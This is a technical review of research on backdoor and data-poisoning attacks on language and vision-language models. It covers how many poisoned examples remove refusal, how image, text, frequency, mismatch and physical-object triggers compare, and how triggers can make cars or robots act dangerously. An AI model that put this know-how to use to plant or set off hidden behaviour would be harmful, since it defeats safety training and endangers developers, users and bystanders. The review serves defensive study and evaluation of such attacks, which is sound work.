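Poisoning a small share of the training data was enough to corrupt the reward model. Without poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the safer answer in about 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, the model preferred the safer answer in 74.5% of pairs without the trigger but only 42.5% of pairs with it. When they poisoned 5% of the data, the share with the trigger fell to 28.2%.

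Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the chat model was much harder. Rando and Tramèr trained chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and in both the backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned about 5% of the data (roughly 2,100 comparisons). They think poisoning that much data may be impractical for a real attacker.

Poisoning reinforcement learning is difficult because the attacker can't write the answers that the model learns from, as they could in ordinary fine-tuning. The chat model has to produce a harmful answer to a request with the trigger before the corrupted reward model can reinforce it. More poisoned data helps the attack by strengthening the reward model's preference for harmful answers and by exposing the chat model to more requests that contain the trigger.

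Even the 5% figure assumes, in the attacker's favour, that nobody checks the annotators' labels and that the developer uses the same requests to train the reward model and the chat model. If the developer used fresh requests for the chat model, the trigger would never appear during reinforcement learning. Filtering harmful requests out of the data wouldn't help the developer, though, since the data is supposed to contain them.

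When the attack worked, it extended to topics that the training data had not covered. When the researchers poisoned only requests about murder, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough, but the attack had a limited effect on other topics.

Without the trigger, the models' average harmlessness score did not fall as the poisoning rate rose, but that score doesn't measure whether a model is still useful. In the sample outputs that Rando and Tramèr published, both models with 10% poisoning answered several harmful requests that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis. These replies count as safe, but a developer who read a few of them would probably suspect that something had gone wrong in training.

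### Does a larger model need more poison?

Researchers had usually described poisoning as a share of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. At a rate of 0.1%, a figure from earlier work, an attacker would have to supply about 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion.

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 text-only models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more clean text, but the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to train the model to output gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

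They measured success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and an increase of 50 was enough to visibly damage the output. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, around 600 times less than the 0.1% rule would require.

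In another experiment, a trigger made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data.

Neither of these behaviours involves refusal, because testing a backdoor against refusal would have required Souly and colleagues to put every model through safety training first. A model without safety training continues harmful text with more harmful text whether or not the trigger is present, so testers can't tell if the backdoor has worked.

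### What the experiment shows about refusal

Souly and colleagues did study refusal, but only in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open text model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. The pattern was the same in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, although the attack needed more poisoned examples.

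One of the Llama models, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and none that didn't. When the trigger was slightly wrong, it still refused 93% of the time. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but this drop isn't a clear sign of tampering, because the same fine-tuning without any poison lowered the score to 50%. The harmless data, which contained no multiple-choice questions, probably caused most of the drop.

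The experiment showed that adding unrelated data doesn't weaken the backdoor, but it didn't test what happens when a developer adds many more refusals. For every poisoned example, the training data contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The clean data that the researchers added contained only harmless questions and answers.

They also didn't vary model size in the refusal experiments. The claim that larger models need no more poison rests on backdoors that made models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that 250 documents may not be enough to teach a frontier model a behaviour as complex as stealing data. None of the experiments used images, and Souly and colleagues say they didn't show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety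 training.

The number of poisoned examples required seems to depend on the behaviour. *SilentCall* reports 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000. As Souly and colleagues also found, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but *SilentCall* required many more.

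| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage of training | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 250 worked, 100 failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | 100 gave an ASR of 96% in one model |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden commands to tools | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | Common from about 1,000, none below 750 |
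| Rando and Tramèr | Compliance with harmful requests | Human feedback, 7 and 13 billion parameters | About 2,100 |

The two studies of refusal got different results from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues used it to plant a backdoor that worked on new harmful questions. Rando and Tramèr found that fine-tuning alone did not produce a backdoor that carried over to new requests, and concluded that reinforcement learning was responsible for the generalisation. One possible reason is that Souly and colleagues started from a model that already had safety training, while Rando and Tramèr started from one that didn't. Another is that Souly and colleagues used poisoned answers that an automatic judge had rated as harmful, while Rando and Tramèr used answers that people had liked less than an alternative. Neither study tested these explanations.

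They also seem to disagree about whether the share of poison matters. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes through data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass with 5%, and took this as a sign that the share matters more than the number of poisoned requests the model sees. But their dataset size was fixed, so the 5% version also contained more distinct poisoned examples, which could also explain the result.

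### Where poison can enter

Poisoning web data requires the least access. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of images with captions, for about $60. That is roughly 40,000 pairs, far more than any number in the table. But the estimate concerns control of the data and doesn't show that a model trained on it would acquire a backdoor. Poisoned captions could teach a model to misdescribe a picture, but they are probably a poor way to teach it to stop refusing, because captions aren't answers to requests.

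Fine-tuning data is a better place to plant a backdoor because it consists of requests and answers. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. An attacker could also infiltrate the contractors who sell data to companies, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this much less than the poisoning of web pages. A few hundred poisoned examples are easier to hide in a large fine-tuning set than in a small one that someone reads through.

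Feedback data can come from paid annotators, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, or from the public. Rando and Tramèr point out that a company that automatically trains its model on users' ratings of answers would be accepting labels from millions of strangers.

Someone who publishes a checkpoint (a file of a model's weights) can poison as much of the training data as they like. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of outside attackers usually assume a poisoning rate of 5% or less, because a larger share would alert the developer. A publisher also doesn't need the model's original training data. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes two methods of planting backdoors in VLMs without it.

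Some attacks on checkpoints involve no training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers planted a backdoor in an AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. An attacker could get the necessary write access to the stored weights by breaking into an employee's account or a storage system, so a company that trains its own models is also exposed.

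Poisoning threatens more than a model's refusal behavior. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Developers who build on other people's data and models depend on the security of everyone who handled them.

### Laboratory demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers planted all the learned backdoors described so far. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from poisoned web pages to a finished model with safety training. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique when Pogorelec (2026) reported on it in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

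*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that malicious files found on public model-sharing sites exploited a file format that can run program code when someone loads a model. Such a file can infect a computer before the model is even used. Safer formats and file scanners address this problem, but they don't examine what the model has learned. A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, contains no program code for a scanner to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a learned conditional instruction.

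The lack of known cases is some evidence that attackers have found easier methods. A false claim of permission can be enough to jailbreak a model, and it takes almost no effort to try. But jailbreaks leave traces in prompt logs, whereas a backdoor in a popular model could go unnoticed until someone used the trigger.

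## Image triggers and how reliably they work

A visual backdoor trigger works only if some trace of it reaches the language model. Software may first crop, shrink or compress the picture, and the vision encoder then reduces it to a few hundred vectors. Researchers have tried six main kinds of trigger, each carrying its signal in a different part of the picture.

| Trigger | What the model must detect | Effect of cropping, resizing and compression |
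|---|---|---|
| Small patch | A local pattern, wherever it lies | A crop can remove it, and shrinking can reduce it to a few pixels |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | A weak signal spread over all the image pieces | Part of it survives a crop, but strong compression can erase it |
| One particular image | The overall content of that picture | Mild changes leave the picture recognisable |
| Change in the frequency domain | An unusual balance of coarse and fine detail | Compression and blur weaken it, in some models far more than in others |
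| Mismatch between image and text | A conflict between the question and the picture | Little, as long as the object stays recognisable |
| Physical object in view | The object, from any angle and in any light | Little, unless the object leaves the frame or becomes tiny |

The entry on frequency triggers comes from measurements with compression and blur. The others are inferences from where each trigger carries its signal.

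Resizing affects patch triggers most. If someone puts a 60-pixel-wide mark on a photo 4,000 pixels wide, and the model's encoder shrinks the photo to 384 pixels wide, the mark shrinks to about 6 pixels. That is less than half the width of the 14-pixel squares that the encoder turns into vectors. A larger mark would survive resizing, but people would notice it more easily.

### The same backdoor with different triggers

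Most papers on backdoors test one trigger on their own choice of models and data, so their results are hard to compare. *BackdoorVLM*, from November 2025, compares 12 attacks under the same conditions. Three use text triggers, five use image triggers and four combine the two. The researchers fine-tuned two open 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 20,000 clean examples and about 200 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%. They trained the language model and projector and left the vision encoder frozen.

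They tried to plant five behaviours. Only one, which the benchmark calls "jailbreak", stops the model from refusing harmful requests. The other four make the model refuse harmless requests, add a fixed sentence to its answers, call one object by another's name (a car is called a banana), or describe a different picture from the one it was shown. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models complied with in the jailbreak experiments.

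| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, without → with trigger | Qwen2.5-VL, without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.6% | 7.5% |
| One word in the question | 0.0% → 99.7% | 1.1% → 100.0% |
| Small patch | 26.1% → 32.3% | 15.4% → 37.2% |
| Wave pattern over the whole picture | 28.2% → 31.0% | 13.3% → 34.6% |
| Second picture faintly blended in | 0.0% → 95.4% | 5.6% → 69.0% |
| One particular image | 0.0% → 99.7% | 0.0% → 100.0% |

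The text trigger and the particular image worked almost every time on both models. The blended picture worked well on LLaVA and less well on Qwen. The patch and the wave pattern mostly failed. On LLaVA, the patch's ASR was 32.3%, only about 6 points above the same model's 26.1% compliance rate without the patch and below the original model's 35.6%. On Qwen, the patch raised compliance by about 22 points, too little for a reliable attack.

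The researchers think the blended picture and the particular image succeed because they change a large area. A patch changes only a few of the image vectors, and in this experiment it appeared in a different place each time. Heat maps of the vision encoder fit this explanation. In models with a working patch backdoor, attention concentrated on the patch. With the blended picture, attention was spread out, so the model may need to detect only part of the pattern. But the size of the changed area can't be the whole explanation, because the wave pattern also covered the entire picture and did no better than the patch.

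### Why the unpoisoned model already complied

LLaVA-1.5 had weak refusal even before poisoning, complying with 35.6% of the harmful requests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also found weak refusal in a version of this model in their blank-image experiments.

Without the trigger, the backdoored models complied with harmful requests less often than the original because the poisoned data also trained them to refuse. For each harmful request with a trigger and a harmful answer, *BackdoorVLM* included the same request without the trigger, followed by a refusal.

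These added refusals may also explain why compliance without the trigger stayed high when the trigger failed. For a model that can't detect the patch, the training examples pair the same requests with harmful answers in some cases and refusals in others. With equal numbers of each, the compliance rate that best fits the data is 50%, whether or not the patch is present. LLaVA's actual rates of 26% and 32% were lower, but close to each other.

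The benchmark measured success by the opening words of the reply. This suits the backdoored models, whose training examples all began with one of two set phrases. It is a cruder test of the original models, which had not learned those openings, so the 35.6% is less certain than the figures near 0% and 100%. The test also doesn't show whether a reply that opened by agreeing went on to give useful help.

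### More poison makes the patch work

Raising the poisoning rate from about 1% to about 5%, or roughly 1,000 examples, made the patch almost perfectly reliable on LLaVA. The model complied with 99.7% of harmful requests when the patch was present and 0.3% when it was absent. The wave pattern also improved, to 66.1% with the trigger and 16.3% without it. The blended picture, which had already worked at the lower rate, stayed at about 96%.

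The model can therefore learn the patch, though less easily than a word. Because the amount of clean data stayed the same, it is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples or their share made the difference. Longer training on the 1% data also made the patch more effective for behaviours that mainly concern the wording of a reply, but it did not produce a reliable backdoor for behaviours that depend on what the picture shows. Too much training reduced the model's general ability.

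Attackers can plant the patch backdoor in almost any part of the model. At a poisoning rate of 5%, training only the vision encoder, only the language model, or the language model and projector together each gave an ASR of 97.1%. Training the whole model gave 99.7%. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small added matrices instead of the original weights, also exceeded 99%.

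The choice of which parts to train mattered more when the goal was to make LLaVA describe a different picture whenever the patch appeared. Training only the encoder succeeded in 85.6% of cases, training only the language model in 45.7%, and training everything in 98.4%.

The encoder result is a warning to developers who download an encoder and keep it frozen, since a backdoor there could remove refusal even if nobody had tampered with the language model. However, the researchers trained the encoder while it was connected to the language model it would later work with. An attacker who publishes an encoder doesn't know which language model developers will connect it to, and the experiment didn't test whether the backdoor still works with a different one.

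### When a trigger has a text part and an image part

*BackdoorVLM* found that models trained on triggers with a text part and an image part learned almost only the text part. An attacker might combine the two to make the trigger harder to set off by accident, for example by having the photo assistant read out plates only when a certain word appears in the question and a certain patch appears in the photo. In the jailbreak experiments on LLaVA, the three combined triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.9% with both parts, 99.9% with the text alone and 0.0% with the image alone. On Qwen, the text alone reached at least 98.9% and the image alone at most 3.6%.

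A small extension of the earlier toy model shows how this can happen. Let *t* be 1 if the text part is present and *v* be 1 if the image part is present, and let the log-odds of complying be

$$s = a + b_{\text{text}}\,t + b_{\text{img}}\,v$$

In the poisoned examples, the text and image parts of the trigger always appear together, so the loss depends only on the sum of their weights. If the model needs a total of 5.9 to comply reliably, weights of 5.7 for the text and 0.2 for the image fit the data as well as an even split. Training tends to favour the part that is easier to detect, and once the loss is low, the model learns little from the other part. With *a* at −2.9, the text alone then produces compliance 94% of the time and the image alone 6%.

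In the real experiment, the model did come to rely on the text part of the trigger early in training. A combined image and text trigger reached nearly 100% after one pass through the data for almost every behaviour, and further training did not teach the model to use the image.

An attacker can counter this by adding training examples that contain only one part of the trigger, followed by the normal answer. The model then has to check for both parts to fit the data. On LLaVA, the results of this training depended on the trigger. An uncommon word paired with a patch of random noise had an ASR of only 24.0% with both parts and 19.7% with the text alone. An optimised patch and text reached 99.3% with both parts and 0.1% with the text alone.

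The researchers concluded that text still dominates even with the extra examples. That is true for several of their triggers and behaviours, but the optimised combination shows that a VLM can learn to require the image. Text seems to dominate because of how easily the model can detect each part and what the training data rewards.

Text may also dominate less in models that control robots. According to *FlowHijack* (2026), these models often rely mainly on vision and react weakly to subtle changes in the text. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports a robot backdoor whose trigger combines the robot's state, something in the image and a marker in the text. The backdoor never activated when any of the three was missing, so a defender who found only two would still see normal behaviour. With all three present, it succeeded in 41% to 70% of trials on a sorting task, at poisoning rates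 of 10% to 30%.

A text trigger also requires the attacker to control the question. An attacker who can only supply a picture to another person's photo assistant needs a trigger that works through the image alone, so the weak results for patches affect this attacker most.

### One image that recalls a jailbreak

The benchmark's particular-image trigger comes from *ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier attack that planted a backdoor against refusal using only image captions. The captions were text jailbreaks, so the model learned to "describe" a certain ordinary-looking photo by writing out the jailbreak.

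The attack then takes two turns. The attacker first asks the model to describe the photo, and the model writes the jailbreak into the conversation. In the second turn, the attacker makes a harmful request, without having typed any jailbreak.

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 9,198 captioned images. Replacing 92 of the captions (1%) with a role-play jailbreak gave an attack success rate of 83.5%. Poisoning a single image gave 60.0%, compared with 8.8% for a model fine-tuned on clean captions. The paper's claim that one image is enough is based on this single-image result.

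The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on which jailbreak the model learned. A second jailbreak, which asks for an answer from a fictional character's point of view, reached only 28.1% with 92 poisoned images and 0.0% with one. The ASR also depends on the first turn. When the attacker skipped the description and made the harmful request directly, it fell from 83.5% to 20.3% for the role-play jailbreak and from 28.1% to 0.4% for the fictional-character one. The attack seems to need the jailbreak written out in the conversation, since the photo alone has much less effect.

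Typing the same jailbreaks into the unpoisoned model had success rates of 48.6% for the role-play version and 69.2% for the other. The image did much better than typing in one case and much worse in the other, so it isn't consistently stronger. Its main advantage is that the user's text contains no jailbreak for a filter to detect.

Tao and colleagues kept a harmful request only if at least one comparison method had succeeded with it, which removed the hardest cases and raised these rates. They also checked the poisoned model's normal behaviour mainly through caption quality and answers to ordinary questions. These checks don't show how well the model still refused harmful requests paired with other pictures.

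The backdoor formed mostly in the language model. The role-play version reached 22.3% when Tao and colleagues trained only the projector, and 65.2% when they trained only four middle layers of the language model. The projector alone probably can't learn to reproduce a paragraph of text from a picture.

*BackdoorVLM* used a simpler version that paired the photo directly with harmful requests and harmful answers. This removed the need for a first turn and raised the ASR to almost 100%. In both studies, the attacker showed the model the exact image used in training. A cropped or compressed copy would probably still work because its content would be nearly the same. But a similar photo of the same scene might also work, so ordinary users could trigger the backdoor by accident.

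### Triggers that are harder to notice

Attackers may want a trigger that people can't see, or a response that doesn't look like an attack. Recent research has worked on both. The next three attacks change a model's captions and answers but don't target its refusals, so their success rates can't be compared with the jailbreak figures above.

Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, hide the trigger in the frequencies of the picture. The Fourier transform describes any picture as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail:

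$$\mathcal{F}(I) = A\,e^{i\varphi}$$

The amplitude *A* gives the strength of each wave and the phase φ gives its position. Phase carries most of the visible structure, so the attack keeps it and mixes some of the amplitudes with those of another picture. A street scene still looks like the same street, but its balance of frequencies has changed.

When the trigger was present, the model added a fixed piece of text to an otherwise normal caption. On Flickr8k, a small photo collection, this worked at least 98% of the time on all three VLMs. On COCO, a more varied collection, it worked 89.3% of the time on BLIP-2, 83.6% on InstructBLIP and 54.5% on LLaVA.

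Prodhan and colleagues controlled the training and poisoned 40% of the data, which gave them a large advantage over the attacker in *BackdoorVLM*. Their results therefore don't contradict the wave pattern's failure at a 1% poisoning rate. They trained only the projector, which was enough to make the model add a fixed text.

Compressing or blurring the triggered picture makes the attack less reliable. On Flickr8k, JPEG compression lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 64.0% for BLIP-2 and from 98.4% to 53.2% for LLaVA. Blurring lowered it to 75.9% for InstructBLIP but to 8.5% for LLaVA. A website that automatically compresses uploads would weaken this trigger but not disable it.

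The trigger relies mainly on broad changes in brightness. It still worked 50% to 56% of the time when restricted to low frequencies, but at most 4% of the time when restricted to middle or high frequencies. Part of the effect may survive JPEG compression because compression mostly discards fine detail. It is harder to explain why the trigger almost always fails on blurred pictures in LLaVA, since blurring also removes mostly fine detail.

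Prodhan and colleagues describe the trigger as imperceptible. At the default strength, pictures with the trigger scored about 0.90 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical to the original. Weaker triggers left the pictures looking more like the originals but worked much less often.

*Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) aims to make the triggered response hard to spot. Earlier attacks usually make the model give the same odd sentence every time, which a simple filter can catch. In *Phantasia*, faint noise over the whole picture makes the model answer a secret question chosen by the attacker instead of the user's. If a user asks the photo assistant what kind of car is parked outside, it might list the main colours in the picture. The answer fits the photo, so the user may take it for an ordinary mistake.

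The attack's measured success depends on the test. For captioning, the hidden task was to write an advertising slogan for the picture. The attack scored 100% on whether the model carried out this task and 20.4% on how closely the slogan matched a reference slogan. The second test probably understates the attack's success, because many different slogans can suit one picture. Four older methods, adapted to the same task, also scored 100% on the first test and 12% to 16% on the second. For questions about pictures, the reported attack success rate was 55% to 73%.

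Tran and Nguyen chose noise as the trigger because it occurs naturally in photos taken in poor light, and they argue that natural conditions could activate the backdoor. The attacker would then not have to insert a trigger, but accidental activations would be more likely and the developer would have more chances to notice the fault.

### A mismatch as the trigger

A trigger can also be a mismatch between the image and the question, neither of which looks suspicious by itself. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model gives the attacker's chosen answer when the two disagree about a colour or an object. For example, a question about a red bus activates the backdoor if the bus in the photo is white, but the model answers normally if the bus is red.

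The attacker needs to control only some of the training examples. The average attack success rate (ASR) was over 98% across four VLMs, and the attack remained highly effective at a poisoning rate of 1%. Models trained on edited pictures also responded to mismatches created by editing the question, with an ASR above 98.7%. This suggests that they had learned to detect the mismatch between picture and question, not traces left by the image editor.

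This is compatible with the dominance of text triggers. The training data included matching pairs of questions and pictures with normal answers, and mismatched pairs with the attacker's answer. A word such as "red" therefore did not predict which answer was correct, and the model had to compare the question with the picture. The extra examples that taught models to check both parts of a combined trigger work the same way.

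People often describe pictures wrongly. Zhong and colleagues mention colour-blind users, children who call every tablet an iPad, and blurry photos that make one object look like another. Such mistakes would set off the backdoor accidentally and would also expose it, especially if it always gave the same answer.

### Objects in front of a camera

An attacker who can't alter the image file may still be able to put an object in front of the camera as a trigger. Most experiments with physical triggers involve cars and robots, where the attacker aims to cause a dangerous action rather than stop the model from refusing requests.

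In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained VLMs to recommend sudden braking or acceleration when an everyday object, such as a football or a red balloon, appeared on the road. They used an image-editing model to add the object to 3,000 road photos, then trained on the edited photos together with the 3,000 originals.

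The first test of the models used another 1,000 edited photos. With a balloon as the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 recommended accelerating for 89.5% of the edited photos and 1.1% of the originals. With a fire hydrant, the figures were 57.8% and 2.1%.

They then tested the model on 150 real photographs, some their own and some from the internet. In the 100 that showed people holding balloons, the model recommended accelerating 92% of the time, though given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 85% and 96%. The backdoor therefore carried over from edited images to real objects at various distances, but it was more likely to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

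The test used still photographs, and no car acted on the VLM's written recommendation. A moving car's camera would capture the balloon in many frames, giving the trigger more chances to work, but the car's other systems might reject the advice to accelerate.

Without the unedited originals, the models recommended the dangerous action in at least 96% of ordinary road photos, so any test drive would have exposed the attack. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with simulated household robots. The trigger was an object such as a vase or a knife, which looks different from each angle and in each light, and ordinary fine-tuning produced backdoors that activated on up to 80% of inputs without the object. Training on pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the object was present made activation much more precise, and the full attack succeeded up to 80% of the time.

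Real objects seem to make more reliable triggers than printed patterns. *Detector Collapse* (2024) tested both on an object detector, a simpler system than a VLM, with the camera 1 to 5 metres away and at angles from 15° to 165°. Fixed patterns became much less effective as the distance and angle changed. A backdoor trained to recognise the features of a basketball remained more effective than the fixed patterns when tested with a real ball.

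Attacks on robots now need less poisoned data, though this has been shown mostly in simulation. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made simulated robot arms carry out a whole task chosen by the attacker when a certain object was in view. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average across four models, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method. The attacker controlled the training as well as the data and could optimise the object's appearance, size and position.

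Results are weaker on real hardware than in simulation. In *AttackVLA* (2025), a backdoored model controlling a real robot arm completed the attacker's task in 50% of cases. It completed 60% of its normal tasks when the trigger was absent, a failure rate high enough that the robot's owner might stop using it before the trigger appeared.

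## Image triggers that need no poisoned images

The visual triggers described so far relied on poisoned training images, but an image can also set off hidden behaviour in a model whose developer never trained it on one. In some attacks, the image imitates a trigger that the model learned from text, or takes effect only when a certain word appears. In others, the attacker tampers with a component before a developer builds it into a VLM.

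### A picture that imitates a word

*Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a VLM that someone has already backdoored using text alone. Suppose the photo assistant reads out licence plates whenever a certain word appears in the question. Its language model receives that word as a vector *e* and has learned to behave differently when *e* is in the sequence. Image vectors enter the same sequence, and if one of them equals *e*, nothing marks it as coming from an image.

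The attacker therefore looks for a small change δ to a picture *I* so that, at some position *i*,

$$v_i(I+\delta) \approx e$$

where $v_i$ is the *i*-th vector that the encoder and projector produce. Wang and colleagues prove that such a picture can be as effective as the original word. But the proof assumes that the encoder and projector can be run backwards, which isn't practical for real ones, and that the position of the vector doesn't matter. There may be no picture that produces exactly *e*, since Lee and colleagues found that image vectors normally enter in a different region from word vectors. The attacker has to settle for a close match, which a program searches for with gradients, as it does for other adversarial images.

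The attacker needs white-box access and must know the text trigger. An attacker who controls the question could type the trigger directly, so the attack is mainly useful to someone who controls only the image or faces a filter that blocks the trigger.

### What a perfect match would do

Using only text, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 13 open VLMs from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each VLM, they paired each of four text triggers with each of four behaviours, which gave 208 backdoored models. The behaviours were refusing harmless requests, insulting the user, calling every film review negative, and complying with harmful requests.

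To get most of the published success rates, researchers replaced about 10% of the image vectors inside the model with the trigger's vectors instead of altering pictures. An attacker who can only supply a picture can't do this, so these tests show how a model would react if the attacker found a perfect match for the trigger.

In one test, the models had to describe 100 ordinary photos. With a single-word trigger inserted in this way, 11 of the 13 VLMs refused at least 99.5% of the time. Six of those 11 also refused often without the trigger, and three of those six always did. The trigger's effect is clear in the other five, including both sizes of Gemma-3, which refused at most 7% of the time without it. The researchers excluded 26 of the 208 models from their analysis of this test because the models showed the planted behaviour all the time or produced empty or non-English replies.

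A single trigger vector was sometimes enough, raising refusals in Gemma-3-4B from 0% to 99%. Longer triggers often did worse. On a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on the language model Mistral, all four triggers worked every time as text, but in the image they worked 100%, 35.5%, 0.5% and 0% of the time. The two least successful triggers were made of several words, and may have done poorly because the model needs several vectors in a certain arrangement.

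A separate test of Llama-3.2 supports the researchers' explanation. Its language model receives image information through separate cross-attention layers, so image vectors never join the text sequence. Replacing even 90% of the image vectors had no effect on its descriptions of photos, although two of the text triggers for refusal still worked every time. This is only one model, so other differences could be responsible.

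The paper also reports that moving the trigger to the image can improve the attack by up to 330%. That figure matches a case on Gemma-3-4B in which the text trigger worked on 18.5% of photos and ten inserted vectors worked on 80.0%. The gain is large because the text trigger had mostly stopped working on photos.

### Mixed results for the jailbreak

In their tests of compliance with harmful requests, Wang and colleagues used only inserted vectors and plain black or white pictures. The table covers one of the four triggers and shows how often some of the models complied when the request came with a black picture.

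| Model | No trigger | Trigger in the image vectors | Trigger in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.1% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| InternVL-3-2B | 9.1% | 45.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 42.4% | 81.1% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.5% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| InternVL-3-1B | 82.8% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 11.1% | 20.2% | 76.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 2.0% | 2.0% | 45.5% |

On Gemma-3-4B, the trigger worked almost as well in the image as in the text. On the three LLaVA models, no trigger placed in the image raised compliance by more than about 10 percentage points, whichever picture the researchers used. A weak backdoor can't fully explain this small effect, because the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna version complied with 76.8% of requests when the same trigger was in the text.

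Without a trigger or a picture, InternVL-3-1B complied with 7.1% of the harmful requests. Adding a black picture, still without a trigger, raised this to 82.8%. The fine-tuning had included refusals, but only in text, and they seem to have had little effect once a picture was present. Someone who tested this model only with text would have thought it much safer than it was.

### Finding real pictures is much harder

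Wang and colleagues also searched for altered pictures that work without access to the model's internals. They compared two methods on eight backdoored models, using 100 photos per model and up to 500 steps per photo. Their own method adjusts each photo towards the trigger's vector, so it needs gradients only through the encoder and projector. Direct optimisation, the usual method for adversarial images, needs gradients through the whole VLM. On the largest LLaVA, each step took about 11 trillion operations with their method and 233 trillion with direct optimisation.

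| Backdoored model | Photos solved by matching the vector | Photos solved by direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL-3-2B | 83 | 24 |
| InternVL-3-1B | 48 | 71 |
| InternVL-3-8B | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, false refusals | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, insults | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0 | 0 |

Matching the vector succeeded on five models, though on two of them it worked for only four photos each. Direct optimisation succeeded on three. Both methods failed on the Mistral version of LLaVA and on the Gemma model trained to insult users, although inserted vectors had worked on every photo in both models. The difficulty seems to be finding pixels that produce the word's vector, at least within 500 steps.

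All eight models had been trained to refuse or to insult, so the paper doesn't show that a real picture can trigger a text backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. It also doesn't compare these pictures with adversarial images made for the same VLMs before they were backdoored. An attacker with the weights could try those images too, so the main advantage shown so far is that the search takes less compute.

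### A picture that waits for a word

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, leave the model's weights alone. They optimise one change δ that an attacker can add to any picture. The model should answer normally until a chosen word appears in the question, and then give the attacker's answer. With equal weight on both goals, the objective over a set of sample pictures $I_k$ and questions $x_k$ is

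$$\min_{\delta} \sum_k \Big[ -\log p(y^{*} \mid \tau(x_k), I_k+\delta) \;-\; \log p(y_k \mid x_k, I_k+\delta) \Big]$$

where τ adds the word to the question, *y*\* is the attacker's answer and $y_k$ is what the model says about the unaltered picture. This has the same two parts as the training loss with poisoned data, except that the attacker adjusts pixels instead of weights.

The main experiments used LLaVA-1.5, and the answer the attacker wanted was a fixed violent sentence. The table shows the share of 200 test cases in which the model produced exactly that sentence under the default settings.

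| Change to the picture | Photos with short questions | Photos with harder questions | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole picture | 52.5% | 61.5% | 72.5% |
| Patch in each corner | 3.0% | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| Narrow border | 89.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% |

The border trigger was the most reliable, but a person can see it. The noise could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the limit within which changes are hard to notice. Larger corner patches raised the figure from 3.0% to 87.5%, so the attack depends heavily on its settings.

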